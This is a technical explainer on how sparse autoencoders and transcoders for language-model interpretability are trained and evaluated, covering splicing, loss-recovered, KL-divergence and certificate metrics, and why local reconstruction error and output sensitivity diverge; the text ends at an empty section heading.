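# Training objectives for sparse autoencoders: local reconstruction, end-to-end losses and faithfulness to the model

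## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the test of substitution

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active features. In a language model, a feature might correspond to Polish surnames or to the past tense. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, train SAEs because the raw activity is a long row of numbers that nobody can read directly. The rewriting always loses some information, and what it loses depends partly on how researchers train the SAE. They can compare its reconstruction with the original numbers, or they can put the reconstruction into the model and compare the model's final outputs with its original outputs.

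### Inside a language model

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still often used in research, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The numbers at any point inside the network are called activations.

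Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the model's neurons.

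Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

```
h′     = h  + Attention(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)
```

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, expands the two equations above to show that the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Researchers therefore say that a block "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it, meaning only that the block takes the vector as input and adds another vector to it. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block by a factor that depends on the vector.

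Studying a model neuron by neuron mostly fails because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. There is even less reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful, because no operation there singles out one axis. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, which is small if few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the effect in small artificial networks. Its predictions fit some observations of real networks, such as the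 extreme polysemanticity of neurons in the first MLP layer of language models, though the paper presents it as much less certain that the geometry of its toy networks carries over. Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for all their features. SAE research takes superposition as a working assumption. If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to recover that set.

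### The autoencoder and its sparsity

An SAE has two parts:

```
encoder:   f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
decoder:   x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
```

Here x is an activation vector with n entries, and f is a list of M feature activations, with M much larger than n. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction x̂ is a constant vector plus the sum of the active features' directions, each weighted by its activation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, gave their SAEs 46,080 features for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.

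In the standard recipe, training minimises a loss of the form

```
‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)
```

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and S penalises lists with many active features. Researchers need some such limit. With more features than dimensions and no restriction on how many can be active, an SAE could copy any vector perfectly and reveal nothing about it. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the number of non-zero entries in f, averaged over tokens. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a large open collection of SAEs, the single-layer dictionaries have target L0 values between 10 and 150.

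L0 is hard to train on because it is a count, so a small change in the weights usually doesn't change it and gradient descent gets no signal. The oldest workaround combines the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, with a penalty on the L1 norm, the sum of the feature activations. The L1 norm has a useful gradient, but it penalises strong activations as well as numerous ones. If a vector consists of a single feature of true strength a, training minimises (a − f)² + λf over the activation f, and the minimum is at f = a − λ/2. Whenever the feature is clearly active, its activation is therefore too low by λ/2, an effect known as shrinkage. The L1 penalty also has a loophole. Halving all the activations and doubling the lengths of the decoder directions halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing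 every decoder direction at length one.

TopK, the method of Gao and colleagues, drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly and the loss is the reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term described below. A later variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.

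JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ. Entries above the threshold pass through unchanged, and entries below it become zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train these thresholds by penalizing L0 directly. A tiny shift in θ usually does not change the loss for a single activation vector, but it does change the average loss over many vectors, because some have entries very close to the threshold. The method estimates the slope of this average loss from the entries within a narrow window around θ. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs gave reconstructions at least as good as those of TopK SAEs at the same L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. All these methods control L0, and the paper's main result is that an SAE trained at the wrong L0 learns the wrong features.

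All three methods can produce dead features, dictionary entries that never or almost never activate. A feature that is never active contributes nothing to the reconstruction and so gets little or no gradient. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation, while Braun and colleagues use 500,000. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die. When they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss, only 7% died in their largest SAE.

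### Transcoders

An SAE trained on the output of an MLP block describes that output but not how the block computed it. This is a problem for circuit analysis, which traces how features at one layer produce features at the next. Even with one SAE before the MLP and another after it, an earlier feature influences a later one through a very large number of nonlinear neurons, so the size of that influence depends on everything else in the input.

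*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, gives the example of an experiment on one text which shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a feature after the MLP. Because the experiment measured the connection on that text only, it does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether there are texts where the Polish surname feature is active and the later feature is not.

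A transcoder avoids the difficulty by taking the MLP's place. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

```
TC(x) = W_dec · σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec
loss  = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + sparsity penalty
```

Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j at the same token is a product of two numbers:

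```
(activation of i) × (decoder direction of i · encoder direction of j)
```

The first number depends on the text, while the second comes from the trained weights and, ignoring normalisation, is the same for every input. Contributions through attention blocks take a similar form if the researcher holds fixed the pattern of which positions attend to which.

This convenience would matter little if transcoders were bad dictionaries. Dunefsky and colleagues compared them with SAEs on GPT-2 small and on two models of 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found transcoders at least on par in sparsity and fidelity. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, too small a difference to favor either. They tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so the fidelity comparison may somewhat favor transcoders.

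In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at once. They then measured how well each method recovered the vectors those neurons write, which are known. The transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.465 for the SAE's, and its normalised reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower. This is good evidence for the transcoder, but the MLP in this model has almost exactly the form of a transcoder, so a transcoder could copy it almost perfectly, which isn't guaranteed for an ordinary MLP.

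One clear advantage of SAEs is that they can work directly on the residual stream, whereas a transcoder needs a particular component to imitate. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges this but still urges researchers to switch to transcoders. It recommends skip transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output so that the sparse features only need to account for what a linear map cannot.

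### Transcoders that span layers

Transcoders trained one layer at a time still produce circuits that are longer than necessary. A feature that appears at layer 3 may stay in the residual stream for ten more layers, and each layer's dictionary may then learn its own copy. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which two features combine to form a third. Per-layer SAEs represent this with 13 features and many connections, most of which show only that a feature has persisted, when three features would be enough.

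The cross-layer transcoder is built for such cases. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer, and they write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

```
ŷ(ℓ) = sum over all layers k ≤ ℓ of  W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k)
```

where a(k) holds the activations of the features that read at layer k. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The cost is considerable. Every pair of an earlier and a later layer needs its own decoder, so a model with 26 layers needs 351 decoders where per-layer transcoders would need 26. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, provide SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer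 transcoders only for the two smallest. Google DeepMind (2025) released the collection in December 2025. Because transcoders of both sorts stand in for whole MLP blocks, most work on replacement models, in which sparse approximations take over many layers at once, uses them in preference to SAEs.

### Splicing

To find out whether a reconstruction has kept what the model needs, researchers put it in place of the original activation and let the rest of the model run. This is splicing:

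```
original:  text → layers 1 to ℓ → x ──────────────→ remaining layers → p
spliced:   text → layers 1 to ℓ → x → SAE → x̂ → remaining layers → q
```

The model's weights do not change, and p and q are the two probability distributions over the next token. The procedure is the same for a transcoder, except that its prediction replaces the MLP's output.

Two quantities compare the spliced model's outputs with the original's. The first is the increase in next-token cross-entropy, which some papers call delta loss. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large text, and the increase is the spliced model's cross-entropy minus the original's. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' full next-token distributions, p and q, by summing p · log(p/q) over the vocabulary.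 It is zero only when p and q are identical.

Two more measures compare only the activations, not the output. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between x and x̂. The fraction of variance unexplained divides that error by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means no improvement on that guess.

The Jacobian of the layers after the splice is the matrix of partial derivatives of their output with respect to the activations they receive. Each entry gives the rate at which one output number changes with one input number. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small reconstruction error gives approximately the change that the error causes in the output.

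An SAE will leave some reconstruction error. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues note, for a given training method and dictionary size, making an SAE sparser rarely avoids making its reconstructions worse. A bigger dictionary reduces the error, but only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of GPT-4 SAEs as a function of dictionary size and L0, and the fit improved substantially once they included a term that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. With 32 active features, their published coefficients put this floor at about a fifth of the variance. The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily large dictionaries, since an infinitely large one could give every activation vector its own entry, though it would then explain nothing.

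An SAE with a fixed L0 therefore has to leave something out, and the training objective determines what. Squared error penalizes two reconstruction errors of equal length equally, even if later layers amplify one and nearly cancel the other. Braun and colleagues object to the standard objective because a feature's effect on squared error may be a poor guide to its importance for the model's predictions. They propose an end-to-end objective that scores the output of the spliced model, so the penalty for an error depends on how much it changes the prediction.

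## Measures of how well a reconstruction preserves the model's output

To compare an SAE trained on reconstruction with one trained end to end, researchers measure how much splicing each one into the model changes the model's output. They mostly use four measures: the increase in cross-entropy, the fraction of loss recovered, the KL divergence, and the rate at which the original and spliced models agree on the most likely next token. The same SAE can do well on one measure and poorly on another. All four measure only the output, so a spliced model could score well on all of them and still compute its predictions differently from the original. Researchers test for this separately by perturbing the activations of both models.

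### Cross-entropy increase

At a single position, the cross-entropy increase is log p(t) − log q(t), where p(t) and q(t) are the original and spliced models' probabilities for the correct token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. One locally trained SAE that Braun and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small raised the loss by 0.145 nats, from 3.139 to 3.284. This means the geometric mean of the correct token's probability across positions fell by about 13%.

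*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) calls this increase a key evaluation metric, and recent papers still report it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports increases for standard SAEs in nine models, from 0.080 nats in Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 in Pythia-6.9B. Model size does not explain the differences, since the increase was 0.176 in Pythia-70M and 0.108 in Pythia-1.4B.

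Comparing such figures between different kinds of site in a model makes little sense. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found consistently larger increases in loss for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although the fraction of variance unexplained was about the same. The likely reason is that a single block's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, which carries everything that earlier layers pass to later ones. The same fractional error therefore changes the stream less when it is in a block's output.

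Replacing an activation with its reconstruction can also lower the loss. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B that lowered the loss from 2.543 to 2.429. Its L0 was 0.0, so it replaced the attention output with practically the same vector at every position. The researchers traced the effect to their text, which differed from Gemma's pretraining data. On that text, the model predicted better with an average attention output at this site than with the real one. Cross-entropy improves with any change that makes the predictions better, but someone who wants to understand a model needs a replacement that also reproduces its mistakes.

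### Fraction of loss recovered

An increase of 0.145 nats is hard to judge on its own. Many papers therefore place it on a scale between the original model and a deliberately damaged one:

```
loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_original)
```

L_ablated is the loss after the researcher replaces the activation with something uninformative, usually a vector of zeros. An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

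The score depends heavily on the ablation. With the GPT-2 small figures above, if the ablated model had a hypothetical loss of 10, the SAE would recover (10 − 3.284) / (10 − 3.139), or 97.9%. If the ablated model instead had a loss of 5, the same SAE with the same effect on the output would recover only 92.2%, and the unrecovered part would grow from 2.1% to 7.8%.

Real baselines vary by more than that. The following figures come from the Gemma-7B experiments of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, where the original loss was 2.543:

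| SAE trained on | L0 | Spliced loss | Increase | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 18.1 | 3.185 | 0.642 | 16.155 | 95.3% |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 22.2 | 3.185 | 0.642 | 30.359 | 97.7% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 22.6 | 2.566 | 0.024 | 2.588 | 47.3% |
| Attention output, layer 27 | 0.0 | 2.429 | −0.114 | 3.082 | 121.0% |

The two residual-stream SAEs damage the model's predictions equally, but the one at layer 13 appears to leave only half as much unrecovered. The MLP SAE causes about 27 times less damage than either but scores less than half as high, because removing that MLP barely affects the model's predictions. The constant vector at layer 27 scores higher than a perfect reconstruction would.

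Zeroing the residual stream is an especially easy baseline to beat. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45. With zeros at layer 13 the loss is 30.36, because the damaged model gives high probability to wrong tokens. With uniform guessing as the baseline, both residual-stream SAEs would score 93.5%. Gao and colleagues also objected in 2024 that zeroing the residual stream does so much harm that even a very poor account of the model's behavior can get a high score.

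Some researchers have moved away from loss recovered. The Gated SAE paper relied on it, but three months later Rajamanoharan and colleagues made the raw increase in loss their primary metric in the JumpReLU paper. Other papers still use loss recovered. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) presents it, with zero ablation, as a measure of an SAE's faithfulness to the original model, and the benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) uses the same formula. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports it alongside the raw increase, which is better practice because a percentage is hard to interpret without the losses used to calculate it. Readers who have the original, spliced and ablated losses can calculate either score themselves.

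### Loss as equivalent pretraining compute

Gao and colleagues instead proposed measuring the spliced model's loss by how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss. This is possible because language models trained with more compute reach a lower loss. When they spliced their SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the loss corresponded to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation.

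The two figures are so far apart because loss falls slowly with compute. If, for illustration, loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher. On the same hypothetical curve, the GPT-2 small SAE's increase in loss from 3.139 to 3.284 would correspond to training with about 40% of the original compute.

This scale avoids the arbitrary choice of what to put in place of the activation, but it needs a reliable curve of loss against compute for the model, which few people outside the developer have. It also measures only the amount of loss, and a smaller model with the same loss as the spliced GPT-4 would probably make quite different errors. The five metrics in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, which follow the *SAEBench* protocol, do not include compute.

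### KL divergence and top-1 agreement

All three scales above start from the probability of one token, the one that came next in the text. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the original model gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the spliced model gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If the first token is the correct one, the cross-entropy is exactly the same. Yet the spliced model has cut the second token to a third of its probability and doubled the third. The KL divergence registers this:

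```
KL(p‖q) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.19
```

KL(p‖q) is the increase in cross-entropy expected on text drawn from the original model's predictions. In the example, the cross-entropy would have risen by 1.10 nats if the second token had been correct and fallen by 0.69 if the third had been. Weighting these changes by the original model's probabilities gives 0.19 again. On real text, the increase also depends on where the original model's predictions are wrong, so it can be negative even though the KL divergence cannot.

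KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters. KL(p‖q), where p is the original model's distribution and q is the spliced model's, heavily penalizes the spliced model for giving almost no probability to a token that was likely under the original. KL(q‖p) heavily penalizes it for putting probability on tokens to which the original gave almost none. In the example above, KL(q‖p) is 0.17, close to the forward value, but the two can differ greatly.

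Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. It matters when the model always outputs its most likely token, because a single disagreement can then change the rest of the text. But it doesn't reflect differences below first place, and a flip between two nearly tied tokens lowers it as much as any other disagreement. The table below applies all of these measures to three invented cases, with the first token correct in each.

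| Original | Spliced | Cross-entropy change | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Same top token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.17 | yes |
| (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | −0.67 | 1.57 | 0.62 | yes |
| (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) | (0.39, 0.40, 0.21) | +0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | no |

In the middle row, the spliced model assigns little probability to a token that was nearly as likely as the top choice in the original model. Cross-entropy improves despite this loss, top-1 agreement doesn't detect it, and the two directions of KL differ by a factor of 2.5. The last row shows a trivial change that is large only when measured by top-1 agreement.

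Papers differ on the direction of the KL divergence. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses KL(original‖spliced), while *C²R* (2026) uses KL(spliced‖original) for a score with practically the same name. Braun and colleagues write their training loss as KL(ŷ, y), where ŷ is the spliced model's distribution. In the usual order this means KL(spliced‖original), though the comma leaves some doubt. The *Pruning* and *C²R* scores also divide by the KL divergence under zero ablation and subtract the result from 1, so they have the same baseline problem as loss recovered. *C²R* describes its score as lying between 0 and 1, but a reconstruction with a higher KL divergence than zero ablation would score below 0.

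Of the four measures, KL divergence comes closest to measuring whether the outputs are the same, but it doesn't account for meaning. Moving probability from "large" to "big" gives the same divergence as moving it from "large" to "small" if the probabilities involved are equal.

### A certificate for the spliced model

Every figure so far is an average over a sample of text and would vary somewhat with the sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, account for this with a certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on the original model's average loss over all text of a given kind. They calculate the limit using the spliced model, and if the splice preserves the model's predictions badly, the limit is too high to be useful.

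The procedure first runs the SAE on a calibration text and collects every feature that appears there into a pool. It then takes a separate evaluation text and adds up four terms:

```
original model's loss ≤ loss of the spliced model, using only features in the pool
                        + average absolute gap between original and spliced loss
                        + Δ × share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool
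                        + allowance for sampling error
```

The sampling allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of bounded quantities. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, since a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore mix the model's predictions half and half with a uniform distribution before computing the loss. Δ is the width of the smoothed loss's range, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B (a bit is 0.69 nats).

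The guarantee holds with 95% confidence for independently sampled sequences of 32 tokens from the English part of C4, a large collection of web text, provided the model and the SAE stay fixed. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate "non-vacuous" if the limit is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. They also compute a stricter version, whose sampling allowance covers every possible pool of the same size, and use it to decide how many sequences are enough. GPT-2 Small needed 2,000 sequences, Gemma-2B 3,008 and Llama-3-8B 5,008. At those sizes, the ordinary limits were 9.2, 8.3 and 8.2 bits, and the stricter limits were 14.0, 16.9 and 16.5 bits. Uniform guessing would give losses of 15.6, 18.0 and 17.0 bits, while the models' measured losses were 7.2, 5.9 and 5.3 bits.

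Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal then tested SAEs at eight layers of Llama-3-8B, where the original smoothed loss was 5.29 bits. Six of the layers are shown here, with the number of sequences at which the stricter certificate first succeeded:

| Layer | Spliced loss (bits) | KL(original‖spliced) (bits) | Top-1 agreement | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 12.05 | 0.8% | never succeeds |
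| 16 | 10.72 | 5.93 | 18.1% | never succeeds |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 150,000 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 90,000 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 10,000 |

The certificate succeeds at layer 20 even though the two models pick the same top token at barely a third of positions. At layer 30, the best of the eight, they still disagree at one position in three. The certificate only requires beating uniform guessing, which is a very low bar for a language model. The spliced model's loss already includes the damage from the splice, and the second term adds that damage again, so with unlimited evaluation text and a complete pool, the limit is roughly the original loss plus twice the gap. A splice that doubled Llama-3-8B's loss would still pass.

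To compare models on equal terms, the experiments kept only 64 features per token, which also put the Llama SAEs at a disadvantage because they were trained to use 192. With 128 features, the layer-30 SAE needed about 1,000 sequences instead of 5,008. In GPT-2 Small, the ordinary certificate hardly varied with depth, so the Llama pattern isn't a general rule about early layers.

The certificate gives a weaker guarantee about the original model than a direct test does. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality to Llama-3-8B itself yields a limit of 5.6 bits. They base the certificate on the SAE because a direct test would provide no information about the SAE, and they limit their claim to predictive behavior. The certificate's separate terms are probably more useful than its verdict, since they show whether a failure comes from poor reconstruction, missing features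 or too little text.

In the Llama results, the ranking of layers also depends on the measure. Layer 24 has a better KL divergence than layer 28, but worse cross-entropy and top-1 agreement. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the model spliced at layer 24 got 64.6% correct and the one spliced at layer 30 got 61.9%, although the KL divergence was more than twice as high at layer 24. The original model got 70.5%.

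### What an average hides

Suppose a splice raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in a thousand and does not change it on the others. On the affected tokens, the probability of the correct answer falls by a factor of almost 150. The average increase is only 0.005 nats, a small fraction of the 0.145 for the GPT-2 small SAE. If the affected tokens are all in one language or on one subject, the SAE could look excellent by its average loss increase and still be useless for studying that language or subject.

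Errors are likely to gather in this way because an SAE has a limited number of features, and training rewards it for using them on whatever comes up often. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that reconstruction error decreases as the input's n-gram (a short run of tokens) becomes more common. *Gemma Scope* broke down the increase in cross-entropy by type of text and found that its SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, and best on a set of formulaic mathematics problems. The paper suggests that the mostly English training data may explain the Europarl result.

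*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared standard SAEs with a variant that scores features by direction and ignores the length of the activation vector. Both explained about the same share of variance overall, but the standard SAE failed on the tokens with the longest activation vectors. This result is about reconstruction, and the effect on the model's output could be smaller or larger.

Averages can hide missing features as well as badly handled inputs. *Gemma Scope* tested SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B in the version tuned for conversation. They raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the tuned model did, but left somewhat more variance unexplained. One possible explanation in *Gemma Scope* is that tuning adds chat-specific features with little influence on next-token prediction. If so, an SAE could lack the features that distinguish a chat model and still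 barely raise the cross-entropy loss. A dictionary's rare features may also be less reliable than its common ones. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) compared the features active in GPT-2 on texts and on their paraphrases, and found that common features responded consistently almost every time, while inconsistent responses were concentrated in rare ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. Their cross-entropy and KL divergence were only modestly worse than those of fully trained SAEs. SAEs whose random decoder directions could change slightly during training matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. A good average score therefore doesn't show that training has found the model's own features.

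The average is still useful, but it should come with a breakdown by type of text and some account of the worst cases. These are needed even with a certificate, because a certificate also concerns an average over one kind of text. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of tokens at random, their certificates remained non-vacuous, but the certificates failed when all the tokens were random.

### The other meaning of "faithful"

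*Beyond Redundancy* and the certification framework both use "faithfulness" to mean output faithfulness, some form of agreement between the spliced and original models' predictions. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) use the word mainly for the match between an SAE's training text and the model that the SAE describes. They suspected that SAEs trained on web text or instruction data learn patterns foreign to the model, so they trained SAEs on text that each model generated from only a start-of-text token.

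Cho and colleagues mainly tested the features. They measured the share that reappeared when training started from a different random seed, counting features as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features reappeared after training on the model's own text, against 13% to 22% for three instruction datasets. Self-generated text had no such advantage over ordinary web text, and in four of five models it gave a lower share than either web dataset. They also counted "fake features", which activate on more than 10% of randomly generated tokens, and found that self-generated text produced proportionally fewer of them in five of seven models.

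Cho and colleagues also report cross-entropy differences, as one of several proxies for faithfulness. But an SAE can be faithful in their sense, because the model wrote its training text, and still change the model's predictions a great deal when spliced in. An SAE trained on web text can leave those predictions almost unchanged.

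## The local reconstruction loss and the errors it ignores

Researchers usually train SAEs on a local objective, which compares the reconstruction x̂ with the original activation x at the same layer. The standard recipe combines the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² with some way of enforcing sparsity. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the reconstruction is 2(x̂ − x), which does not depend on any later layer. Local training therefore takes little compute, but the loss does not reflect how an error affects the model's output.

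### What local training saves

Because the loss needs only x, researchers can run the language model once, save its activations and train SAEs on them. That run can stop at the layer they want to study. For an SAE halfway up GPT-2 small, this skips six of the 12 layers and the final step that produces the next-token probabilities. Skipping that final step saves a lot in models with big vocabularies. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, put the output for a text of 1,024 tokens in Gemma 2 2B at about 262 million probabilities. The activations at one layer for the same text contain about 2.4 million numbers.

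Researchers can also shuffle saved activations. Neighboring tokens in a document tend to have similar activations, so a batch of vectors from many documents gives a better estimate of the average gradient than a batch of consecutive tokens. Shuffling doesn't work with an end-to-end loss, because the later attention blocks need each text whole and in order. Researchers can use the same saved activations to train SAEs of many sizes and sparsity levels.

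Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16,384 features on saved GPT-2 small activations at about 315,000 tokens per second, not counting the time taken to produce the activations. Saved activations take up a lot of storage, however. At two bytes per number, one layer of GPT-2 small's activations for 100 million tokens takes up about 154 gigabytes, and models with longer vectors need more. End-to-end training, which runs the later layers forward and backward at every step, took Braun and colleagues 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

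### Why equal errors can have unequal effects

A second-order expansion of the KL divergence shows how much a small reconstruction error changes the model's output. Let p be the original next-token distribution, and suppose that splicing in the reconstruction adds Δz_i to the logit of token i. The divergence is then exactly

```
KL(p‖q) = log Σ p_i · exp(Δz_i) − Σ p_i · Δz_i
```

This is zero when the logits do not change. Its slope is also zero there, because a divergence can't be negative and so has its minimum at that point. The lowest-order term that remains is quadratic:

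```
KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Δzᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Δz
```

The matrix in brackets is the Fisher information of the distribution with respect to the logits. The expression multiplies out to half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore has no effect, as it should, because a constant shift leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025), a paper on language models that compute with sparser activations, derives the same expansion.

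For a small error e in the activation, the change in the logits is approximately Je, where J is the Jacobian of the later layers. Substituting this gives

```
KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ eᵀ F e      with   F = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J
```

F is the output's Fisher information pulled back to the SAE's layer. It measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each direction of activation space. If J maps a direction to zero, small errors in that direction don't affect the output, but squared error still counts them in full. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) call this an "objective-metric mismatch" because SAE training uses a different measure of distance from the one defined by the model's predictions. They did not compute F in their experiments.

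*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) have the same quadratic term in the expansion, so the direction of the divergence matters only for larger errors.

A small squared error does guarantee a small divergence. To second order, the KL divergence is at most ½ λ_max ‖e‖², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F, the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Yin and colleagues prove a similar bound for the logits: the divergence is at most half the squared length of the logit change. They take the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ to be 1, but it can't exceed ½, so the bound could be twice as tight. Both bounds are set by the most sensitive direction, so they don't distinguish between two errors of the same length.

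Suppose an activation varies independently along two directions, A and B, and the SAE may use only one feature:

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 9 | 1 |
| Sensitivity (entry of F) | 0.02 | 2 |
| Squared error if the SAE omits it | 9 | 1 |
| KL divergence if the SAE omits it | ½ × 0.02 × 9 = 0.09 | ½ × 2 × 1 = 1.0 |

Local training uses the feature for A, because omitting B adds only 1 to the squared error. Training on the output uses it for B, which makes the squared error nine times larger but the divergence 11 times smaller. In general, the local loss ranks directions by variance, and the output loss ranks them by variance times sensitivity, which here is 0.18 for A and 2 for B. The two objectives conflict only because the SAE doesn't have enough features to represent both directions.

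Sensitivity also varies from token to token, since F depends on p. If only two next tokens are possible, the squared change in their logit difference is multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and 0.0099 when the model is 99% sure of one, so the same change matters about 25 times less in the second case. Squared error weights both cases equally. An activation can also influence predictions at later positions through attention, and F then has one term for each affected prediction, added together.

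The approximation is less accurate for larger changes in the probabilities. In the earlier example where probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) became (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), it gives 0.21, close to the true values of 0.19 and 0.17 for the two directions of KL. Where (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) became (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), it gives 2.59, but the true values are 1.57 and 0.62. At a divergence of 1.0, as for direction B, the formula is already better for ranking errors than for predicting their exact effect.

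### Equal error, different information

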